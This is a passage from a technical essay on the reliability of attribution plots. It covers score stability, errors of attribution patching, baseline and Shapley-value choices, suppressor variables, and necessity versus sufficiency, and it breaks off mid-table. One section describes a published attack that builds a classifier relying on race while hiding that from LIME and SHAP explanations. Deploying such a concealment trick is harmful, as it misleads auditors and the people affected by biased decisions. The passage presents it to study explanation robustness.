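Méloux and Peyrard's team measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small by intervening on one input at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean, and for gradient-based estimates it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many inputs reduces this noise, but a list of top scores can still change a lot from one sample to another. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times, with replacement, and compared the connections selected each time. The number of connections in both sets, divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. Two sets of equal size with that score share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a result stable.

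**Across wordings.** Paraphrasing the prompts changed the selected connections less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.80. Individual latents can be more fragile. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each token. When they increased both k and the number of latents in an autoencoder for GPT-2, the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65% to 58.5%, while for common latents it fell from 99.8% to 95.6%. The increase in k explained most of the decline. Latents just above the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

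Adding words can have a larger effect. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), putting adjectives before a noun switched off about half of the latents that had been active at the noun in the models' deeper layers. A peak at a rare latent may therefore depend on the exact phrasing of the prompt.

**Across random seeds.** *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds and compared how SHAP ranked their features on a fixed test set. The order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and some pairs changed places in about half of the comparisons. When the test set varied too, 37% of pairs were unstable.

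Some results are much steadier. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains an attribution method whose average benchmark score over three seeds was 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04. On one task, though, the main seed scored 2.99 and the three seeds averaged 2.50. A steady benchmark score also does not guarantee that the same features rank highest in every run.

Plots can remedy this by showing the variation. *RoSHAP* (2026) recalculates SHAP scores on resampled data and favours features that are consistently active, strong and stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) estimates how far down a ranked list the order remains reliable. Ending a plot at that point would be better than defaulting to ten bars.

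### What a caption should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies. The right-hand column below shows the checklist applied to an invented plot of GPT-2 Small's latents on film reviews.

| | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, exact output, and whether the scores are for one input or many | GPT-2 Small; "wonderful" minus "awful" logit; mean over 500 reviews |
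| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any change made before drawing | 32,768 latents at one layer; signed, not rescaled; ten largest by absolute value |
| 3 | Baseline | Each latent's mean activation over 10,000 texts |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | One latent at a time moved to its mean |
| 5 | Path or sampling method | Gradient at the input only |
| 6 | Mathematical properties the scores have or lack | Not complete |
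| 7 | Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | First-order estimate; 95% intervals from 1,000 resamplings of the reviews |
| 8 | Result of a randomisation test | Rank correlation of 0.03 with scores from a randomised model |
| 9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Correlation of 0.6 with measured ablation effects; average top-ten overlap of 0.7 across resamplings |
| 10 | Known problems that may apply | Curvature; concepts split across latents |

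This is Sarpong and Commey's proposal, not an agreed standard, and their survey does not cover sparse autoencoders. For latents, a caption should also give the number of features searched, the height of the tallest bar under a stated null, and whether the researchers chose and tested the feature on separate data.

Item 7 needs more care than one of their examples suggests. For a credit model explained with Tree SHAP, their entry says the computation is exact and has no sampling error. This is true of that one trained model, but if the lender retrained it with another seed, the top two reasons for a rejection might swap.

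## When the gradient estimate differs from the real effect

Attribution patching can put a peak in the wrong place even with a fixed model and prompt and no sampling noise, because it estimates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Nanda introduced it as a linear approximation to activation patching, so if the output changes nonlinearly between the current activation and the new one, the estimate can have the wrong size or sign.

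### Where the error comes from

M(a) is the output as a function of one activation, a. If an intervention changes a by δ, the gradient estimate of the effect is M′(a) × δ, where M′(a) is the slope at the activation's original value.

The slope usually changes along the way. If it changes at a constant rate M″(a), its average over the whole move is M′(a) + ½ M″(a) δ, and multiplying this average by δ gives the real effect. In general the rate changes too, which leaves a remainder:

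M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a) δ + ½ M″(a) δ² + remainder

The first term on the right is the estimate, and the other two are its error. Doubling a small intervention doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error. If M″ changes by at most L per unit of a, the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6. If a component's activation is a list of numbers, M″ becomes a matrix of second derivatives, H, and the second-order term becomes ½ δᵀHδ.

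For example, if M(a) = ln(1 + a) and a increases from 0 to 3, the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3, but the real effect is ln 4, or about 1.39. If another feature had a linear effect of 2, the plot would peak at the first feature, although the second has the larger effect.

Adding the second-order term makes this estimate worse. M″(0) is −1, so the term is ½ × (−1) × 9 = −4.5, and the corrected estimate is −1.5, which has the wrong sign. The correction assumes that the slope keeps falling at its initial rate, but the fall slows down. Taking smaller steps improves the estimate. Three steps of length 1, with the slope and second derivative recalculated at the start of each, give 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.278, or about 1.15. Ten steps give 1.37.

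The S-shaped function tanh causes a different problem. It rises steeply through zero and flattens out just below 1. Moving the input from 0 to 3 again gives an estimate of 3, but the real effect is 0.995. The second derivative of tanh is zero at 0, so the second-order correction is also zero, and a check based on it would not detect that the estimate is about three times the real effect.

| Estimate for a move from 0 to 3 | ln(1 + a) | tanh(a) |
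|---|---|---|
| Slope only | 3 | 3 |
| One second-order correction | −1.5 | 3 |
| Three corrected steps | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Real effect | 1.39 | 0.995 |

The direction of the move also matters. When the input goes from 3 down to 0, the logarithm's starting slope is ¼, so the estimate is −0.75 and the real effect is −1.39. The estimate is now too small in size instead of too large. For tanh, the starting slope is about 0.01, so the estimate is only −0.03 when the real effect is −0.995, and a feature like this would have almost no bar in the plot.

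### Features that the gradient misses

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared attribution patching with real activation patching in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters. They identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

**Saturated attention.** An attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1 by comparing the current token's query vector with the earlier token's key vector. As one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. If a head already gives one token nearly all its weight, the slope for that token's key is close to zero, even when replacing the key would shift that weight to other tokens. This is the reverse of the tanh example. Kramár and colleagues' fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all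 queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra runs of the model. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a similar failure for edges, the connections between components, and proposes a version of integrated gradients to fix it.

**Cancelling effects.** A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 2 and its indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 10%, the estimated total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the real one. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates prevents a cancellation through any one layer from hiding the component. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this fix greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. Two of the three highlighted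 neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as you would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its case is less clear. The fix helps less with averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues worry more about missing components than about false peaks. A researcher who actually patches each component, starting with the tallest bar, will discover the false peaks but will probably never test a component with no bar. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of low-scoring components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed. They expect attribution patching to work better for neurons and attention heads than for whole layers, because replacing a larger component tends to have a less linear effect.

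### A reliability score and a correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that earlier fixes target the wrong source of error, which comes mainly from how the network downstream of a component responds when that component is changed. They compared the curvature of local functions, such as a neuron's activation function, with the curvature of the model's final output. Across three model families, the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, much worse than no correction.

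One of their results for neurons fits this conclusion less well. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for interventions on a neuron's input but only 4% for interventions on its output. Only the activation function lies between the two, so it seems to be responsible for much of the error at the input. Kramár and colleagues had scored neurons at their outputs for this reason. In practice, it is better to score a neuron after its activation function than before it.

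Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the second-order term with the estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. The logarithm example scores 4.5/3 = 1.5, a clear warning, although the actual error is only 54% of the estimate. The tanh example scores 0. Zhang and Wang recommend using the bound for the remainder when the second-order term is zero, but for tanh this bound is 9, which is too large to help much when the estimate is 3.

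One backward pass gives the slope, and a second gives the product Hδ without computing the whole matrix H, so the score takes about three times as long to compute as attribution patching. In a test on Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Most of the difficulty was with the quarter of components that had the smallest effects. In each of the other three quarters, the score ranked a bad estimate above a good one more than 97% of the time.

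The correction adds the second-order term to the estimate. It reduced the typical error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons' inputs. For neurons' inputs in Pythia-410M, it reduced the error from 35% to 12%, whereas Zhang and Wang's reimplementation of Kramár and colleagues' method reduced it only to 34%.

When reading peaks, errors on the most important components matter most. The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the names task, the model has to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

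| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

Pythia-410M behaves like the logarithm. The change in activation is so large that a single correction overshoots and increases the error, while five smaller steps bring the error slightly below its uncorrected level. The result for facts is more worrying because averaging the slope at ten points along the path left an error of 40.6%, even though this average would equal the real effect with enough points. Either the output bends too sharply for ten points to capture, or something other than curvature is contributing to the error.

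One attention head in GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated words, had a real effect of 0.77 on the names task, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 flagged the problem. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th, a big improvement that would still leave the head out of a top-ten plot.

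The correction improves the sizes of the bars much more than their overall order. Before correction, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across models and tasks, and one correction changed it by at most 0.015. The correction can still help identify the most important heads. On a task about comparing years, the estimates identified 83% of GPT-2's five most important heads with five corrected steps, up from 70%.

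Correcting every component isn't always necessary. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, correcting only the components with reliability scores above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement of correcting them all, with 28% of the computation. A cutoff of 0.3 was too strict in Pythia-410M, where it selected 7% of components and lowered the median error by only 10%.

### Learning from a few real interventions

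Researchers can also measure some of the errors directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that the same components tend to be wrong in the same way across prompts. Averaging over more prompts therefore doesn't remove these errors, and a plot with very narrow confidence intervals can still be wrong.

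Their method actually patches a small sample of components, takes the median error of the gradient estimates and shifts the estimates for all untested components by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on patching the components with the tallest bars. However, both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so patching the tallest bars may be good enough if you only want to find the largest effects.

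A related method estimates each component's usual error from earlier prompts. It reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual questions, but increased it by 52% for one model on the names task. The researchers think the error increased because they had measured errors mainly on prompts where the component's estimate was large, and these prompts were not representative.

### How much the agreement varies

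In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found fairly weak agreement between the estimated and real effects of edges in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. Attribution patching explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the researchers took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as they should be.

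The slope probably doesn't show this. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and the same spread would also give a slope of 0.52. Their evidence for particular edges is better. They gradually moved the activations of the most overestimated edges from the original value to the replacement, and the output's curve flattened, much like the logarithm's.

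Despite these errors, on two of three tasks attribution patching was better than an automated search based on activation patching at recovering the edges that earlier researchers had identified. The scores can evidently help narrow a search even when many of them are inaccurate.

The agreement can also be almost perfect or almost absent. Zhang and Wang found correlations above 0.999 between estimated and real patching effects for about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions and patched the attention outputs of layers in the part of each model that generates movements. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.09 in π0.5, which is not significantly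 different from zero.

The errors in π0.5 were worst when Wulff and Cangelosi reversed a direction in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right". Attribution patching predicted larger positive effects for these changes than for any other type, but the effects measured by activation patching were negative, so somebody reading the tallest bars would have got their sign wrong. Leaving out the direction changes raised the rank correlation only to 0.25, so they don't explain the whole disagreement. The size of the components doesn't explain it either, because the researchers patched whole layers in both models. The two models differ in several ways, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Good agreement between the two methods in one model is therefore weak evidence that they will agree in another.

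These studies all treat activation patching as the correct answer, but Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that its result can also include the patched component's interactions with the states of other components. In GPT-2, these interactions exaggerated the importance of some components and hid others. They prove that the interactions are negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two activations. So strong curvature can make the estimate less accurate and the real intervention harder to interpret.

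### Autoencoders that keep only the top k latents

Gradients also miss jumps in activation, such as those in autoencoders that keep only the k latents with the highest encoder scores. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so the third is inactive. If an intervention in an earlier layer raises only the third latent's score, to 3.1, that latent replaces the second. Its activation jumps from 0 to 3.1, and the second latent's activation drops from 3 to 0. A gradient calculation that keeps the original selection predicts no change in either.

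In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set single latents to zero in five public pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers. This changed which latents the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in activations.

Li's remedy adds the predicted change to every latent's encoder score, including those of inactive latents, and then selects the top k again. On one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, which keep 16 of 32,768 latents, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The standard calculation had an error of only 0.075 for a pair of autoencoders without a top-k rule, so the rule seems to cause most of the problem. On a data-centre chip, rerunning the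 relevant part of the model was faster than Li's method for typical numbers of interventions, and it gives exact results.

The new selection predicted the latents better but the model's output worse. Li inserted the predicted latent activations into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 logits with the new selection and 0.146 with the original one, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes more than the model's own activation does. In the real model, a change in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cancels the excess, but Li's test kept that part fixed. Much of a latent's sudden jump therefore comes from the autoencoder's cutoff, and the model has no jump of the same size.

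## Baselines, unrealistic inputs and correlated features

Rerunning the model avoids the errors of a gradient estimate, but the peak still depends on the baseline, because every attribution score is measured relative to one.

### Choosing a baseline

Common baselines, according to Sarpong and Commey, include zero for every feature, the average of the data, a sample of real inputs, and a neutral version of the input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Suppose a model computes f = a × b, and the input has a = 1 and b = 1. Integrated gradients gives these scores:

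| Baseline (a, b) | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |

The baseline output is 0 in every row, so all three plots divide the same change of 1. In the first row b has no bar, although setting b to 0 would bring the output to 0. Integrated gradients multiplies by each feature's distance from its baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline scores zero whatever the model does with it. With an all-black baseline, which is common for images, black pixels score zero even if the model recognises an animal by its black patches.

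*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests that a lender could use a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. But someone who saw the plot without knowing the baseline could easily conclude that the model ignores age.

Averaging over many baselines avoids the automatic zero, but the scores then depend on how common each value is. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2. Suppose the first is 2 in 90% of the data and the second is 2 in 10%. When both are 2, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.9. The model gives both features the same weight, so the second bar is taller only because a 2 is rarer for that feature. Sundararajan and Najmi count the unequal scores as a failure of symmetry.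 Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think they make sense, because the value further from its average does more to make the output unusual.

### Two versions of Shapley values

For Shapley values, there are two main ways to choose values for the features missing from a group.

The **interventional** version draws them from the whole dataset, ignoring the features that are present. The **conditional** version draws them only from cases that match the features that are present. If a loan applicant is 19 and years of employment is missing, the interventional version might fill in 30 years, while the conditional version uses only values that occur among 19-year-olds. In symbols, for a group S:

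interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, only the conditional version keeps the correlations between present and missing features.

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that ignores one of its two features. In a version with simpler numbers, the model is f = a, and b always equals a. Both features have a mean of 0, and both are 1 for the input being explained.

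| Features present | Conditional output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when b is present alone. In the conditional version, knowing that b = 1 implies that a = 1, so the expected output is 1. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives ½ to each. In the interventional version, a stays at its average of 0 when b is added, so b never changes the output, and a scores 1 and b scores 0.

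The conditional version has given half the credit to a feature the model never uses. When the correlation is imperfect, the unused feature can even have the taller bar. If a and b are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.85, then at a = 1 and b = 1.5 the conditional scores are 0.36 for a and 0.64 for b. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, simulated this model and found that the conditional version ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of inputs.

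### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, Kernel SHAP approximates it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to using the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately made it worse.

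The argument against the conditional average is causal. Observing that a = 1 also provides information about b, so the conditional average mixes the effect of a with the effects of features correlated with it. Setting a to 1, by contrast, does not change b. For example, someone can change the age on a loan application and leave everything else the same, so the effect of age on the program's output does not depend on how age and employment affect each other in the world.

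Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar conclusion from the principle that a feature the model never uses should score zero. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and it used only three. The conditional version still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They worry that someone who deliberately kept a sensitive feature out of a model would see a bar for it and wrongly conclude that the model relied on it.

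They also found that if none of a patient's exact measurements occur elsewhere in the data, all ten features get the same score and the plot has no peak. This happens because the first feature added is enough to identify the patient, so it receives the whole difference from the average, and every feature is first equally often. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a value must be to count as a match.

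Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) raise the opposite concern about sensitive features in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on the field for sex. The fine-tuned model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, because other fields can reveal much of the same information. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but conditional scores gave similar explanations for both models. An auditor who used only interventional scores might clear a model that treats men and women almost exactly as the original did.

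Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use two experiments to argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. In the first, a model estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Setting the features with the highest interventional scores to their averages reduced the estimated risk much more than doing the same for those with the highest conditional scores. This was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional score equals the change from setting a feature to its average. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group. The conditional version found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

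The second experiment is a good reason to use conditional scores to learn about biology, but not to find out what a model does. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend interventional scores for most explanations of models.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both versions have serious problems. One is that the conditional version's scores depend on which features are listed. For example, suppose f = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent and average 0. For an input with a = 1 and b = 1, the scores are 2 and 3. Listing an exact copy of b as a third feature changes them to 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the peak moves from b to a although the model is the same.

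*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes accounting for real-world causes, so that setting one feature also changes the features it affects. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes combining the two versions by splitting the score into parts. The choice is still disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a source of controversy, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

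The interventional version seems clearly better for testing whether changing a feature would change the output, because it gives a score of zero to any feature the model ignores. However, it does this by running the model on inputs that may not occur in reality.

### Inputs the model never meets

In the copy example, the interventional version runs the model on inputs such as a = −1 and b = 1, although b always equals a in real data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Almost any replacement for the third feature alone produces an impossible combination. Training gives the model no reason to behave sensibly on such inputs, but its behaviour there still affects the scores. (The same problem affects tests that evaluate a plot by removing features.)

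Models that are identical on all real data can therefore have very different plots. If b always equals a, these three models always give the same output:

| Model | Interventional scores (a, b) | Conditional scores (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| f = a | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| f = b | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| f = 2a − b | 2, −1 | ½, ½ |

The interventional scores correctly describe each formula. The differences matter only if a and b could diverge, for instance because of a data-entry error or a change in the population.

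For more complicated models, unrealistic inputs can produce wrong scores for the case being explained. Frye and colleagues trained a 100% accurate outlier detector on synthetic data with 20 features that are normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In outliers, the first five features take the opposite value from the rest, so an explanation counted as correct if those five had the highest scores. Interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional version failed because it mixed values from different data points, which created new outliers that the detector then flagged.

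### Models built to hide what they use

Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can exploit unrealistic inputs. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs, yet LIME and SHAP explanations gave that feature little or no credit.

An attacker can hide a model's use of race from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which query the model on altered copies of real data points. The attacker makes similar copies and trains a detector to tell them from real data. The final model uses race when the detector classifies an input as real, and an unrelated column otherwise. Real people then get decisions based on race, but the explanation is based mostly on decisions that used the unrelated column, so the plot peaks at that column.

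Conditional scores depend only on how the model behaves on realistic inputs, but the attack can still mislead them when features are correlated. Taufiq and colleagues repeated it on data about criminal defendants and about crime in US communities, this time making the unrelated columns correlate with race. Both interventional and conditional scores then ranked an unrelated column first more often than they ranked race first. The interventional scores failed because of the unrealistic inputs, and the conditional scores failed because they share credit between correlated features.

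Their own method, ManifoldShap, sets features to chosen values, as the interventional version does, but discards any resulting input that a detector classifies as unrealistic. It ranked race first for most people and never ranked an unrelated column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap, though, because the method and the biased model used the same boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs. A real auditor would have to guess where the attacker had drawn that boundary.

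ManifoldShap also makes some errors on unaltered models. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.85, it ranked the unused feature first for 4% of inputs, while the interventional version never did. When Taufiq and colleagues changed the model only on very unlikely inputs, the share rose to about 10% for ManifoldShap and more than 50% for the interventional version.

An earlier compromise, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for less. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. In their example, the model depends only on the first of two features, but multiplying by the density cancels that feature out and leaves only the second, so the feature the model uses scores zero.

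### Suppressor variables

Correlated features can also produce a tall bar that is right about the model but misleading about the world. Suppose that

a = signal + noise

b = noise

and that the label a model has to predict is the signal, which is independent of the noise. The best model is f = a − b, because subtracting b removes the noise from a. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 4, then a = 5, b = 4 and the output is 1. With zero as the baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give scores of 5 and −4.

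The model depends on b, since changing b alone from 4 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 5. But b by itself carries no information about the label. Statisticians call b a suppressor variable because it improves predictions only by letting the model correct for noise in another feature. The height of its bar depends on the noise. If the noise were 40 instead of 4, the scores would be 41 and −40, but the output would still be 1.

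Wilming, Budding and colleagues give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023). A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its blood marker differs between them. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets an attribution score. A doctor who saw the plot might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

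Switching to conditional Shapley values does not solve this. If the signal and noise are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 4, the conditional scores in the example are about 0.65 for a and 0.35 for b, so the bar for b is now positive instead of negative. Knowing b alone doesn't change the expected output, but once a is known, learning b does, so b still gets credit.

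In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Most popular methods fail this requirement, including SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores for a two-feature problem similar to the one above. They showed that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

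One exception is the *pattern* method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output across the data. In the example the output equals the signal, which is independent of b, so b scores zero.

Benchmarks with known answers support the same conclusion. Wilming, Budding and colleagues trained linear classifiers on synthetic images in which only certain pixels carried information about the class, while a distracting pattern affected both these and other pixels. Most of the methods they tested could not distinguish the informative pixels from suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the pattern method to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear explanation such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with that explanation's output among similar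 inputs in the training data. In a small nonlinear example with one suppressor, LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients all gave the suppressor substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it scores close to zero. PatternLocal also outperformed the other methods on a benchmark of images containing Tetris-like shapes.

### Explaining the model or the data

One objection is that a plot is supposed to explain the model, and the model does use b. Gjølbye and colleagues accept part of this. They compare features with the model's output rather than the true label, because a comparison with the label would explain the task instead of the model.

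Haufe and colleagues reply that explaining only the model's formula does not give people what they need from explanations. Doctors compare a plot with what they know about a disease, and scientists look for features worth studying, so both need to know whether a feature is associated with the outcome. Similarly, a high score for race may mean that the model bases its decision on race or that it is removing the effect of race from another feature.

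In a model like f = a − b, changing b alone has a large effect on the output. Some people still question whether the model "uses" b, because a change in the noise that a and b share would change both features together and leave the output the same. But that is a change in the world that reaches the model through both features, not an intervention on b alone.

Whether the bar at b is a false positive therefore seems to depend on what the plot is for. It would be a false positive for a doctor looking for causes of a disease. For an engineer checking the same model, it could be the most useful bar in the plot, because the output would jump from 1 to 5 if a faulty sensor recorded b as 0, and a pattern plot would give no reason to check that sensor.

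## Why a large score does not show that a feature is necessary

A feature can get a large score without being necessary for the decision, even when the score is exact and the baseline is sensible. An attribution score usually averages a feature's effect over many situations, such as the points on a line from the baseline to the input or the orders in which features are added. Whether the feature was necessary depends on only one situation, in which that feature is missing and all the others keep their actual values.

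### Definitions

As in the formula for Shapley values, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a group S have their actual values and all the others are at their baselines. Suppose that the model answers yes when its output is above a cutoff c, that it answers yes to the input being explained, and that it would answer no to the baseline. Then for a feature i:

- The **contribution** of i is its attribution score, φᵢ, which depends on the method.
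- i is **necessary** if v(all features except i) ≤ c, so that removing i alone changes the answer to no.
- i is **sufficient** if v(i alone) > c, so that adding i alone to the baseline changes the answer to yes.

Necessity and sufficiency depend on the baseline and the cutoff, but not on the attribution method. A feature is unnecessary exactly when all the other features together are enough for a yes.

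### Two models with the same plot

Two example models, min(1, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1), each have two features, a and b. Both features are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and the cutoff is 0.5.

| | min(1, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one feature | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients (a, b) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
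| Shapley values (a, b) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Is each feature necessary? | no | yes |
| Is each feature sufficient? | yes | no |

Removing a leaves the output of min(1, a + b) at 1 but reduces the output of max(0, a + b − 1) to 0. The two functions have identical plots, so a reader can't tell from the plots whether removing a would change the output.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores because it averages slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output of min(1, a + b) rises during the first half of the line and then stays flat, while the output of max(0, a + b − 1) stays flat and then rises. In both models, each feature has a slope of 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, and the average is the same whichever half comes first.

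For two features, the Shapley value of a is

φₐ = ½ [v(a) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(b)]

The bracket with v(a) is the effect of adding a to the baseline, which determines whether a is sufficient. The bracket with v(both) is the effect of removing a from the full input, which determines whether a is necessary. The brackets are 1 and 0 for min(1, a + b), and 0 and 1 for max(0, a + b − 1), so the average is ½ for both functions. With n features, each of these two effects has a weight of only 1/n, and the rest of the score comes from adding a to groups of intermediate size.

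The loan application from the opening section contained both patterns. A short credit history and high utilisation mattered only together, as in max(0, a + b − 1). In the variant with two fields for missed payments, either field alone was enough, as in min(1, a + b).

Gradient times input does distinguish the two models. At (1, 1), min(1, a + b) is flat, so the scores are 0 and 0, while max(0, a + b − 1) has a slope of 1 for each feature, so the scores are 1 and 1. Occlusion gives the same scores. But gradient times input is not a reliable test of necessity. As we saw with min(1, x), it can give a feature a score of 0 even when removing that feature would reduce the output to 0.

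Comparing a feature's occlusion score with the distance to the cutoff shows whether the feature is necessary. But occlusion still can't distinguish min(1, a + b) from a model that ignores a and b, because both would produce plots with no bars.

### The same bars with different margins

A tall bar can belong to an unnecessary feature even when the model just adds its features together. Suppose three features contribute 4, 3 and 3 to the margin between two answers, and the baseline margin is 0. The final margin is 10, and removing the feature with the tallest bar leaves a margin of 6, so the decision stays the same. Other baseline margins give different results with exactly the same bars:

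| Baseline margin | Final margin | Margin without the 4 | Margin without one 3 | Necessary features | Sufficient features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
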